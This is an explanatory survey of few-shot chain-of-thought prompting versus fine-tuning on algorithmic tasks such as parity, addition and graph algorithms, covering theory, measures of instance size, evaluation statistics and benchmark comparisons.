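# Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning on algorithmic reasoning tasks: accuracy and consistency across instance sizes

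## Background: worked examples, fine-tuning and instance size

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time, based on all the text before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Two common ways to teach a model a step-by-step procedure, such as long addition, are few-shot chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning. Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting places a few solved problems, with their working, in the prompt before a new problem, and leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on many problems of that one kind, so that its weights come to encode the procedure. On tasks with an exact method of solution, the two approaches often give quite different accuracy, and the gap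 can widen, close or reverse as the problems get longer.

### Algorithmic tasks and the parity example

A task is algorithmic when one fixed procedure solves every instance of it. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen et al., 2021) describes such a task as a function that a short program can represent. Multiplying two numbers and finding a path through a graph are algorithmic tasks, but summarising a novel is not. Algorithmic tasks are convenient to study because a few lines of code can generate new instances of any size, so a model cannot simply have memorised the test. Answers can also be graded without a human judge. The program that solves the task supplies the right answer, and where several answers are right, as with plans for restacking blocks, a program can carry out the proposed plan and check whether it reaches the goal.

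The simplest useful example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the string 0 1 1 0 1, which has three ones, so its parity is odd. A step-by-step solution reads the bits from left to right and keeps a running parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd. Each one in the string flips the running parity, and each zero leaves it unchanged.

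| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit read | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the trace, the written record of the algorithm's intermediate states on this instance, and its last entry is the answer. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so the rule for a single step is the same at 5 bits and at 5,000. This makes parity a clean test of whether a model has learned the procedure or only something that resembles it on short strings.

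### The same instance in three teaching formats

Here is the 5-bit string as the last line of a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The first two lines are exemplars, or solved instances, and the model has to continue the third.

```
bits: 1 0 1        parity so far: 1 1 0        result: even
bits: 0 1 1 1      parity so far: 0 1 0 1      result: odd
bits: 0 1 1 0 1    parity so far:
```

A model that picks up the pattern writes 0 1 0 0 1 and then "odd". The steps it writes before its answer are its chain of thought. For fine-tuning, the same string becomes one item in a large training set, and the item can be written in two ways.

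```
answer-only pair    input: 0 1 1 0 1    target: odd
trace pair          input: 0 1 1 0 1    target: 0 1 0 0 1, odd
```

Answer-only fine-tuning trains the model to output the answer immediately after the bits, while trace fine-tuning trains it to write out the running parity first. Both adjust the weights to make the target more probable given the input. At test time, the model receives only the input.

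Nye and colleagues introduced the trace format under the name "scratchpad". They argued that a transformer that must answer immediately uses the same amount of computation for hard and easy problems. They kept the architecture and changed the target text. For 29 + 57, the target has one line showing that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, a second showing that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carry 0, and then the answer, 86. They also applied the idea to line-by-line traces of Python programs, and tested it with both few-shot prompting and fine-tuning.

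Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the prompting format its usual name a little later, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each of their exemplars has an input, a chain of thought in everyday English, and an output. They credit earlier work on written reasoning in neural networks to Ling and colleagues (2017), who trained a model from scratch to work through math word problems in writing, and Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who fine-tuned a pretrained one. They showed that a large enough model needs only a handful of examples, with no training for this purpose.

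One of Wei and colleagues' test tasks is equivalent to computing parity. A coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Wei and colleagues and Anil and colleagues both used this task, with correct chains of thought that teach different procedures. In Wei and colleagues' exemplars, the chain of thought counts the flips and then judges whether the count is odd. Anil and colleagues' chain of thought gives the coin's state after every person, which makes it a trace in the strict sense.

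Prompting changes only the context, the text that the model reads before it answers, so a single model can go from parity to an unrelated task in the next request. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of math problems. But the exemplars take up room in the prompt, and the model has to process them along with every question.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and most of the work and expense come before the model is used. For addition, Nye and colleagues used 100,000 examples and trained for 5,000 steps of 32 examples each. The parity data sets of Anil and colleagues contained a million strings. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. Their longest runs cost $50,000 with answers alone and $40,000 with traces. Wei and colleagues worried that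 writing out reasoning steps for a whole training set could be prohibitively expensive. This concern mostly doesn't apply to algorithmic tasks, because the program that solves an instance can print its trace.

The Python model of Nye and colleagues could generate at most 512 tokens, and only 212 of 500 test problems had traces that fit within that limit. Context windows are much larger now, but each token of a trace still requires a pass through the whole network, so longer traces take more computation.

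Comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning rarely hold both the model and the amount of task data constant. Prompting typically uses a few exemplars and a very large general-purpose model, while fine-tuning uses thousands of examples and sometimes a much smaller model. When the fine-tuned model does better, the information in the extra examples may explain the result as well as the weight updates do.

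### Why writing steps down changes what a transformer can compute

A forward pass is the computation that turns the text so far into one new token. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a bounded number of operations that depend on one another, however long the input. Once the model writes a token and reads it back, the next pass can start from the result of the last, so a chain of T tokens gives T passes in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how the number of intermediate steps affects what a transformer can compute. With no intermediate steps, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A logarithmic number of steps adds little. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, a transformer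 can simulate any finite-state machine, and with polynomially many it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The theorems concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, at a numerical precision that grows slowly with input length, and the constructions need a slightly generalised form of the usual layer normalisation. The claim that one pass cannot simulate every finite-state machine also depends on the standard but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

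He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the limit on a problem that fits the theory well. The problem can be pictured as rotating an object that has 60 possible orientations. The input lists n rotations, and the model must name the final orientation. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation solved every length up to 128. Models without written steps were given the correct running result as a training signal at every position, which is about as much help as training can give, but they tracked only about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. When a four-layer model wrote only every second or every fourth result, its accuracy was no better than guessing. The content of the steps also matters. Wei and colleagues had found that when models were prompted to write a row of dots instead of the working, accuracy was about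 the same as with no working.

At the precision Merrill and Sabharwal assume, some transformer can compute parity in a single pass on strings of any length, because majority gates can count the ones and the count determines the parity. If precision stays constant as the strings grow, no transformer can. The difficulty is getting training to find the solution. He et al. trained four-layer transformers from scratch on strings of 8 to 256 bits. With traces, accuracy was 100% at every length. With only the final answer as the target, it was 66% at 8 bits and 50%, the level of guessing, at longer lengths. But when the same kind of model answered in one pass after training with the running parity as a target at each position, 15 of 18 runs reached at least 99.7%, so the network could represent the solution even though training on bare answers did not find it. Scale and pretraining reduce this difficulty,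 since the large pretrained models that Anil et al. fine-tuned on bare answers did learn parity at the lengths used in training.

Theory gives some reason to expect the difference. With a trace, each step is a function of two bits, the old parity and the new input. In one pass, the model has to learn a function of all the bits at once, and flipping any bit reverses the answer. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive an upper bound on the error that grows linearly with string length when the model writes steps and exponentially when it does not. These bounds are for an idealised learner, and because they are upper bounds, the exponential one does not prove that one-pass training must fail. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) comes closer to an impossibility result for one-pass training. It shows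 that when gradients contain a tiny, unfavourable error, no iterative training method can reduce the prediction error with only polynomially many gradient queries. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reports experiments on the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, in which models with written steps needed exponentially fewer training samples.

### What "size" means

Instance size, meaning how large one problem is, can be measured in several ways. One is input length, such as the number of bits in a parity string, digits in a sum, blocks in a stack or nodes in a graph. Another is the number of steps the procedure takes. The two are equal for parity with one trace entry per bit, but in other tasks the number of steps can grow faster than the input. School multiplication of two k-digit numbers needs k² single-digit products, so going from two digits to four doubles the input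 length and quadruples the number of products. Anil and colleagues define length as the number of state changes on the way to the answer, which they judged to be the more relevant measure for transformers. In parity, only a one changes the state, so by this measure a 30-bit string with three ones is short and a 30-bit string with 25 ones is long.

Dziri and colleagues use a computation graph to capture how the steps depend on one another, which neither of those measures does. Each value that arises while the algorithm runs is a node, with an arrow to every value computed from it. The inputs are the source nodes. A node's layer number is the length of the longest path to it from a source. The reasoning depth of the instance is the largest layer number in the graph, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that must be done in sequence. Reasoning width is meant to capture how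 many values one has to keep track of at once. They define it as the mode of the nodes' shortest distances from a source, but that mode is a distance and not a count, so the sensible reading is the number of nodes at the most common distance. They also use average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth.

Two programs of the same length show the difference. Each has five assignments and ends by printing e.

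```
chain              fan
a = True           a = True
b = not a          b = not a
c = not b          c = not a
d = not c          d = not a
e = not d          e = b and c and d
print(e)           print(e)
```

In the chain, each line depends on the line before it, so the depth is 4 and the average parallelism is 5/4. In the fan, b, c and d depend only on a and can be computed at the same time, so the depth is 2, the width is 3 and the average parallelism is 5/2. A model that writes a trace records five values in either case, but a model that must answer in one pass has to work through twice the depth in the chain. Anil and colleagues tested transformers on Boolean programs much like these and found that depth tracked difficulty better than the number of lines did.

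Depth depends on the procedure as well as the instance. He et al. draw three circuits that combine eight inputs: a left-to-right chain of depth 7, a balanced tree of depth 3 that combines them in pairs, and a single wide gate of depth 1. The wide gate is possible only when the answer depends on counts, as it does for parity. The trace in the table above makes the model follow the chain. A model that answers in one pass can learn a shallower procedure, but whatever it learns may not work on longer strings.

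For any measure of size, the sizes that appear in the exemplars or training data are in-range, and larger sizes are out-of-range. Length generalization means staying accurate on instances longer than any shown. Which instances count as longer depends on the measure. For example, a 40-line program of depth 3 may be out of range by line count but well within range by depth.

### Measuring accuracy and consistency

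Consistency across sizes is how little a model's accuracy on a task changes with instance size. An overall average doesn't show this, because a model that scores 90% on short, medium and long instances has the same mean as one that scores 100%, 100% and 70%, although only the second is less accurate on long instances. The basic evidence is therefore a curve of accuracy against size, and interpreting it requires knowing how each point was produced.

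The usual scoring rule is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if all of it is right. A researcher can apply it to the final answer or to the whole trace, and the two scores can differ. In parity, for example, two errors in the running total cancel out, so a faulty trace can end in a correct answer. Step accuracy is the share of single steps the model gets right when every earlier step is given correctly. Whole-run accuracy is the share of instances the model solves exactly when it continues from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. It tends to be lower than step accuracy because errors accumulate.

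Partial credit can mislead because a model can get part of an answer right through a shortcut. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so 47 × 36 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. Dziri and colleagues measure such shortcuts by relative information gain, (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about a part Y of the output and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains when a part X of the input is known. For the last digit of a product, given the last digits of the factors, the value is 1. They found that models learned such patterns and got the outer digits of products right while the whole answer was wrong, so scoring by digit would overstate these models' ability to multiply.

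Exact-match scoring is biased against prompted models when they are compared with fine-tuned ones. In Nye and colleagues' test on short Python programs, prompted models traced the program but ended with the variable name v0, where the format required "output". Their accuracy was roughly zero under strict scoring and 26.5% when the researchers accepted the value under v0. A fine-tuned model has seen the format hundreds of times, so strict scoring lowers its accuracy much less.

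Yes/no tasks also have an accuracy floor. Random guessing scores 50% on parity, compared with 1 in 60 on the rotation problem and almost 0% on a ten-digit sum. If a model solves a share k of the instances and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy on parity is k + (1 − k)/2, so 90% accuracy means it solves 80% of instances, and the 66% in He and colleagues' 8-bit test means it solves about a third. The floor holds only if both answers are equally common at each size. When Anil and colleagues measured size by the number of ones, every string of a given size had the same answer. Fine-tuned models that tended to give one answer therefore scored near 100% at some out-of-range sizes and 0% at others, and their average was no better than guessing.

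Scores also have sampling error, because a test uses a finite number of instances and another draw of the same size would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas. For accuracy p on n independent instances, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. When two scores come from separate sets of instances, as they do at two different sizes, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. At 90% accuracy, the formulas give the following values.

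| Instances per size | Margin on one score | Margin on the difference between two sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 points | ±17 points |
| 100 | ±6 points | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

With 100 instances per size, a drop from 90% to 84% between neighbouring sizes may be noise, and with 25 instances, so may a drop from 90% to 75%. Margins are wider near 50%, the chance level on a yes/no task. With 100 instances the margin there is ±10 points, so a score of 58% on parity is compatible with guessing. In a curve of twenty points, on average one will have a 95% interval that misses the true value. A steady decline over many sizes is therefore much better evidence that accuracy falls with size than any single drop.

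The plus-or-minus formula is unreliable on small tests. With 25 instances at 90%, its upper end exceeds 100%, and if the model gets all 25 right, the interval has zero width, as though the result were certain. This matters here because in-range accuracy on algorithmic tasks is often perfect or close to it. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations with known true accuracies and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 instances. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. For 25 right out of 25, Wilson gives roughly 87% to 100%. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of generated reasoning puzzles with adjustable length, reports Wilson intervals for every combination of model and condition.

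All these formulas assume independent instances. If a test asks several questions about each of a few graphs, results on the same graph tend to be correlated, and Miller found that allowing for such clusters could triple the standard error. When a prompted and a fine-tuned model answer the same instances, analysing the difference instance by instance can reduce the standard error. If their results correlate at 0.5, the margin on the difference at 90% accuracy and 100 instances falls from 8 points to 6. Results at different sizes cannot be paired this way, because a 5-bit string has no counterpart among the 40-bit ones. Generating more instances can still narrow the margin, and for an algorithmic task this takes little beyond computing time.

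## Accuracy at the sizes a model was trained on

At the sizes they were trained on, models fine-tuned on traces have been more accurate than prompted models on algorithmic tasks, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. The gap is hard to interpret because most of the studies fine-tuned one model and prompted a different one. Several also gave the prompted model no worked steps, so they don't test few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

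### Conditions of a fair comparison

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the prompt. The task needs an exact specification, the two methods need equal resources, and the score has to mean the same thing for both. An algorithmic task meets the first requirement because a program defines it. In practice, the other two require the same base model, the same examples, tuning of both methods, and a comparable score.

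Using the same model and examples for both methods separates the effect of the method from the effects of model size and extra data. Tuning each method matters because poorly chosen exemplars or too short a training run can make it perform below its potential. Ghosh and colleagues found that the median best number of passes through the training data was 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models. They note that some earlier studies in which prompting did better had fine-tuned for only one pass, or for two to five. Among the studies in which fine-tuning did better, they point to different model sizes and unequal numbers of examples.

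Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting are hard to compare on a single score. Researchers often measure learning by loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the right text. But fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the text that comes before the test item, so a lower loss under one method doesn't show that the model learned more from it. Exact match on the final answer avoids this problem but still favours the fine-tuned model when the answer format is unfamiliar, as it did in the Python test of Nye and colleagues.

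To find out which method gets more from each example, one has to give both the same number of examples. But someone who already has a program that prints traces mainly wants the higher accuracy, and can reasonably compare a few exemplars with 100,000 training traces, as long as the prompt is close to the best possible. The studies of algorithmic tasks described below used two to four exemplars, or none.

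### Small trained models against large prompted ones

The broadest comparison is in *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), which covers thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including sorting, searching, string matching and graph problems. A generator produces an instance of any size with its trace and answer. For insertion sort on the list 5 2 4 3 1, the trace is the list after each insertion: 2 5 4 3 1, then 2 4 5 3 1, then 2 3 4 5 1. The answer is 1 2 3 4 5.

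The researchers trained one copy of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on all thirty algorithms at once, with 10,000 instances at each training size. Insertion sort had ten training sizes between 4 and 31, while bubble sort had only 4, 5 and 10, because its traces are longer. The published training set, *CLRS Text Training Datasets* on Hugging Face, has 2.15 million examples. The researchers tested the model without exemplars at every size up to 64 that fitted in its context. These included trained sizes, sizes between them (such as 6 to 9) and larger sizes, where the model barely generalized. For comparison, they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, with two exemplars per prompt.

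Gemini did not reach comparable results in any of the cases. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because each point on the accuracy curves averages five fresh sets of 125 instances, which gives a margin of about ±2 points at 90% accuracy and ±4 at 50%. The researchers published these accuracies only as curves, and their written conclusion is more about how the models rank than how far apart they are.

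The result says less about chain-of-thought prompting. The paper has no description of the two exemplars, so they may have shown traces or only answers. Even with traces, two exemplars in this format would be hard to learn from. To keep the text short, the generator prints only the variable that eventually becomes the answer. The paper's example for Bellman-Ford, an algorithm that finds the shortest paths from one node of a graph to all the others, looks like this:

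```
start             0 1 2 3 4
after one pass    0 0 0 3 4
answer            0 0 0 1 2
```

Each position stands for a node, numbered from 0, and its entry is the preceding node on the best path found so far. In the answer, node 3 has the entry 1 because the route through node 1 costs 1 + 2 = 3, while the route through node 2 costs 2 + 2 = 4. The trace omits these costs, which determine every entry. A prompted model has to work out what the entries mean and compute the costs internally. Gemma was trained on 100,000 instances of this algorithm.

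*Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAGMA, a related benchmark built from five of the same graph algorithms. Breadth-first and depth-first search explore a graph from node to node. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths from one node, Floyd-Warshall finds them between all pairs, and Prim's algorithm finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every node. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,000 complete runs (800 for five-node graphs), which they split into about 3,000 training items. They compared these models with GPT-4o, which they neither fine-tuned nor gave exemplars.

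The table shows the share of intermediate steps each model got exactly right on graphs of 5, 10 and 14 nodes. The fine-tuned model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on intermediate steps.

| Algorithm | Fine-tuned Llama: 5 / 10 / 14 nodes | GPT-4o: 5 / 10 / 14 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 93% / 74% / 54% | 13% / 11% / 7% |
| Depth-first search | 74% / 70% / 76% | under 1% at all three |
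| Dijkstra | 61% / 42% / 55% | 29% / 10% / 1% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 65% / 53% / 31% | 19% / 1% / 0% |
| Prim | 63% / 48% / 56% | 13% / 2% / 0% |

Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy throughout, but accuracy was not always consistent across sizes. Between 5 and 14 nodes, the trained model's accuracy changed little on depth-first search but fell by 39 points on breadth-first search and by 33 on Floyd-Warshall, although the training data covered these sizes. The scoring probably explains part of the fall on Floyd-Warshall, because one error makes the whole step wrong and a complete answer lists a distance for every pair of nodes. A connected graph with 5 nodes has 10 distances, and one with 14 nodes has 91.

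These are also step accuracies, not whole-run accuracies, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps in every test.

GPT-4o's scores probably understate its knowledge of the algorithms. In the paper's Dijkstra example, the prompt asks for the distances between nodes, but the expected first reply is an empty list because the algorithm has not settled any distances yet. A model that gave all the correct distances in its first reply would get no credit for that step. The fine-tuned models learned this convention from their training data, while GPT-4o had to guess it until it had earlier steps to copy. Exact match also penalised answers without the expected opening label, and the error analysis found that missing labels were a persistent problem for every model.

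MAGMA's appendix also has some odd entries. Three of the four models trained on steps score exactly 0% at ten nodes on all five algorithms, but well above zero on most of them at nine and eleven. Some scores are identical at 15, 20 and 50 nodes, so the table above stops at 14. On Prim's algorithm at 14 nodes, Llama-3-8B scores 58% when trained on final answers and 57% when trained on steps, although MAGMA reports in the text that training on steps gives a large advantage on intermediate steps. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence for training in general than for training on steps in particular.

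Newer studies often use the same design. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) reports on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, fine-tuned on 8,454 programs with their traces. The task was to list which functions call which others when a program runs. The score was F1, which combines the share of listed calls that are correct with the share of true calls that the model lists. After training, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) scored 65.1 and the largest (32 billion) scored 71.2. Without exemplars, GPT-5.4 scored 60.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9. So by 2026 a strong general model could match a specially trained one on this task without exemplars, whereas GPT-4o had been far behind on the earlier task in 2024. The two tasks and their scoring differ too much to measure the improvement.

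A prompt that asks for reasoning but contains no examples is also a weak test of the few-shot method. In the most extreme case, two small models prompted this way completed none of 1,800 runs (Podstawski, 2026, *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*).

### One model taught both ways

Nye and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They prompted and fine-tuned the same 137-billion-parameter model, using the same trace format, on short synthetic Python programs containing small integers, loops and if-statements. The prompt contained three examples. The training set had 400 programs with three inputs each, or about 1,200 program runs. Accuracy on 200 test programs was as follows:

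| | Answer only | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 11% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |

With traces, fine-tuning scored 15 points higher than prompting. The margin on that difference is about ±9 points if the two scores are independent, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The prompted model's 26.5% comes from lenient scoring, which accepted the wrong variable name. Under strict scoring, the gap would have been about 41 points. Traces also helped more than fine-tuning here, since the prompted model with traces beat the model fine-tuned on answers alone.

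The methods ranked differently on polynomials. Nye and colleagues asked models to evaluate expressions such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, using steps that worked out each term separately. Prompting with four exemplars that included these steps gave 20.1% accuracy, fine-tuning on answers alone gave 31.8%, and fine-tuning on steps gave 50.7%. The fine-tuned model had 8 billion parameters and the prompted one had 137 billion, so the larger model's size did not make up for having four exemplars instead of 10,000 training problems. But because the models differed, the 30-point gap doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

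Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting using the same models and the same examples. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on artificial languages, each defined by a grammar. In one language, one part of a string can be 3 1 or 1 2 3, and the next part can be 6 5 or 6 4 5, so 3 1 6 5 is a legal fragment and 3 2 6 5 is not. They sampled up to 1,024 strings from a language, then either trained a model on them for up to 50 passes or put as many of them as would fit in its prompt. For each method, they used the number of passes or repetitions that worked best.

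They then tested whether a model had a lower loss on new legal strings than on strings with a single error. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen legal string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Each comparison is between two losses from the same model under the same method, so the score has the same meaning for both methods.

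After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With prompts of up to 32 strings, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. At equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning did better in most models of around 7 billion parameters, and its lead generally grew with the number of strings. The exceptions were Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, where prompting was close behind. Prompting also depended more on the symbols in the strings, and it did worst when the researchers wrote the same grammar in tokens that were rare in pretraining.

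When Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the new languages, fine-tuning lost its advantage and the two methods performed about equally. Both did well only on the language closest to the original. The test changed the rules and not the length, so it doesn't show how the methods would perform on longer instances of the same task. The study also matched the methods on data but not on computation.

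The strings in this task have no intermediate steps, so there is no chain of thought. The results show that fine-tuning can teach a pattern better than a prompt with the same examples, but worked steps might narrow or widen that gap. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tests written reasoning on logical deduction. Few-shot prompting beat a plain instruction to reason step by step, and fine-tuning beat both, but the benefit of fine-tuning depended heavily on the style of the training solutions.

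Fine-tuned models don't always do better than prompted ones when both get the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through training, then tested several kinds of generalization, such as reversing a relation. Overall, the prompted models could generalize more flexibly. The fine-tuned models improved when their training data also included inferences that a model had made from prompts. These tests did not involve running an algorithm, but they are a reason not to assume that Ghosh and colleagues' in-range result holds for every task.

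The next table sets the main comparisons against the four conditions, with a last column for whether the exemplars showed their steps.

| Study | Same base model | Same examples | Both methods tuned | Comparable score | Steps in exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLRS-Text | No | No: 2 against at least 20,000 per algorithm | Not reported | Yes, if both know the format | Not described |
| Taylor and colleagues | No | No: none against about 1,000 runs | Training only | No | No exemplars |
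| Nye and colleagues, Python | Yes | No: 3 against about 1,200 | Training only | After a change in scoring | Yes |
| Nye and colleagues, polynomials | No | No: 4 against 10,000 | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Python experiment is the best of these tests of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, but it is from 2021, and its model could read only 1,024 tokens at a time, which left little room for more exemplars. An experimenter could now put hundreds of short traces in the prompt and train the same model on those traces. None of the studies in the table did this, so for tasks with written steps, we don't yet know how much of the in-range gap comes from the weight updates and how much from the extra examples.

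### Why training helps in range

A large set of traces gives a model more evidence about the rule. Several procedures may give the same answers on two or three exemplars but different answers on the next instance. Thousands of varied instances rule out most of the alternatives, at least for instances like those in the training set. Fine-tuning's growing lead in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation, since each extra string is further evidence about the grammar.

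Training also teaches the model format conventions that it couldn't infer from knowing the algorithm, such as the variable name in the Python test and the empty first list in MAGMA. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* supports this with an error analysis. In small models, most of the remaining errors were bookkeeping mismatches, which the training data resolved. In larger models, most were failures to understand the program, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning on 8,454 programs could not supply that ability. This suggests that some of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from learning how to write the answer down, and a better prompt or more lenient scoring could also provide that benefit.

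Large training sets also cover rare cases that a few exemplars may miss. In long addition, one such case is a column whose digits sum to 9 and which also receives a carry. The model must write 0 and pass the carry on. For two random five-digit numbers, the chance that at least one column does this is about 17%. Two random exemplars both miss the case 68% of the time, and eight all miss it 22% of the time. In a training set of 10,000 sums, about 1,700 would include it. A pretrained model can probably handle this case already, so such an omission matters more for an unfamiliar procedure, where the exemplars may be the only evidence of what to do.

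If the benefit comes from coverage, fine-tuning on only a few traces should help less, and two studies fit that prediction. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned their 137-billion-parameter model on 374 human-written Python problems, with three inputs each. It got 5% of test problems right with traces and 10% with answers alone. These programs used many more data types and language features than the synthetic ones, so about the same number of examples covered much less of the task.

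*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) reports a similar failure when a much newer model, QwQ-32B, runs compression algorithms forwards and backwards. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 87 to 98 traces per algorithm. It improved in one direction or the other but could not keep high accuracy on all four tasks. They conclude that training on traces cannot overcome the model's difficulty in keeping track of a changing state. With so few traces, though, the experiment can't rule out that more data would have worked.

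A model can also reach high accuracy without learning the rule if its training data has good coverage. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) presents evidence that transformers doing arithmetic rely on training cases close to the test problem. Fine-tuning on traces did not remove this dependence, because a trace shows the result of each step but not the rule that produced it. Prompted models showed signs of the same behaviour. At sizes within the training range, a large training set contains many close cases, so a fine-tuned model can score near 100% whether it has learned the procedure or only imitates those cases.

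## What worked examples in a prompt leave unspecified

The traces in three or four exemplars can all be correct and still fit many different procedures. Something other than the traces must then determine which procedure the model follows.

### How many rules fit one sum

*Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with the sum 182 + 376. The method taught in school adds the digits from right to left.

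| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ones) | 2 and 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 (tens) | 8 and 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 (hundreds) | 1 and 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The answer is 558, and the true rule is to carry when the total is 10 or more. But the carries in the last column of the table also fit the rule "carry when exactly one of the two digits is odd", because 8 and 7 are the only such pair. They fit "the second column always carries" as well. A trace that lists only the digits and the carries gives no reason to prefer the true rule.

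The rules disagree on other sums, such as 123 + 452. The true rule gives 575, the odd-digit rule gives 1685 because it carries a 1 from every column, and the second-column rule gives 675.

Adding exemplars eliminates wrong rules, but slowly. For their own addition prompts, Zhou and colleagues used 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145, which have 11 columns between them. These are enough to rule out both of the wrong rules above. However, the only column totals that occur are 4, 7, 9, 10 and 15, and the two that carry are both multiples of 5, so "carry when the total is a multiple of 5" fits all 11 columns. A column total can be anything from 0 to 19, so 15 possible totals never appear. The exemplars are consistent with all 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways of deciding which of those 15 should carry.

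### How a model chooses between rules

Most of those 32,768 rules are absurd, and a model is unlikely to adopt them because pretraining makes some rules more probable than others before it reads any exemplar. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in two versions of GPT-3. In one test, the prompt had 16 labelled reviews. Every review labelled 1 was a positive movie review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. When the researchers tested the models on reviews where sentiment and topic implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, both models mostly went by sentiment.

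Such a bias is useful when it matches the intended rule. It usually does for addition, since pretraining text contains many correct sums. It doesn't help with an unfamiliar procedure, and it may hurt when the procedure resembles a familiar one, because the model may follow the familiar one instead.

In text classification tasks where two rules were plausible readings of the exemplars, Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less obvious one. With no help, the newer version of GPT-3 followed that rule in an average of 31% of cases. That rose to 52% when some exemplars contradicted the competing rule, to 55% with a written instruction, and to 64% when each exemplar came with an explanation of its label. Explanations helped most, but the model still failed to follow the intended rule about a third of the time.

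*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how exemplars identify the intended task. It treats the model as an approximate Bayesian learner that starts with a set of tasks from pretraining and updates their probabilities with each exemplar. After N exemplars, the model's prediction error is at most βe^(−αN) plus a term for how far the real model departs from the ideal learner. The number α measures how much an average exemplar favours the true task over its closest rival, and β covers factors that don't depend on N, such as the task's initial probability. If the true task and a rival give the same output on an exemplar, that exemplar adds nothing to α. For instance, Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city". More pairs of that kind would never separate the two tasks, but the single pair Australia → Sydney does,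 because Sydney is Australia's largest city and not its capital.

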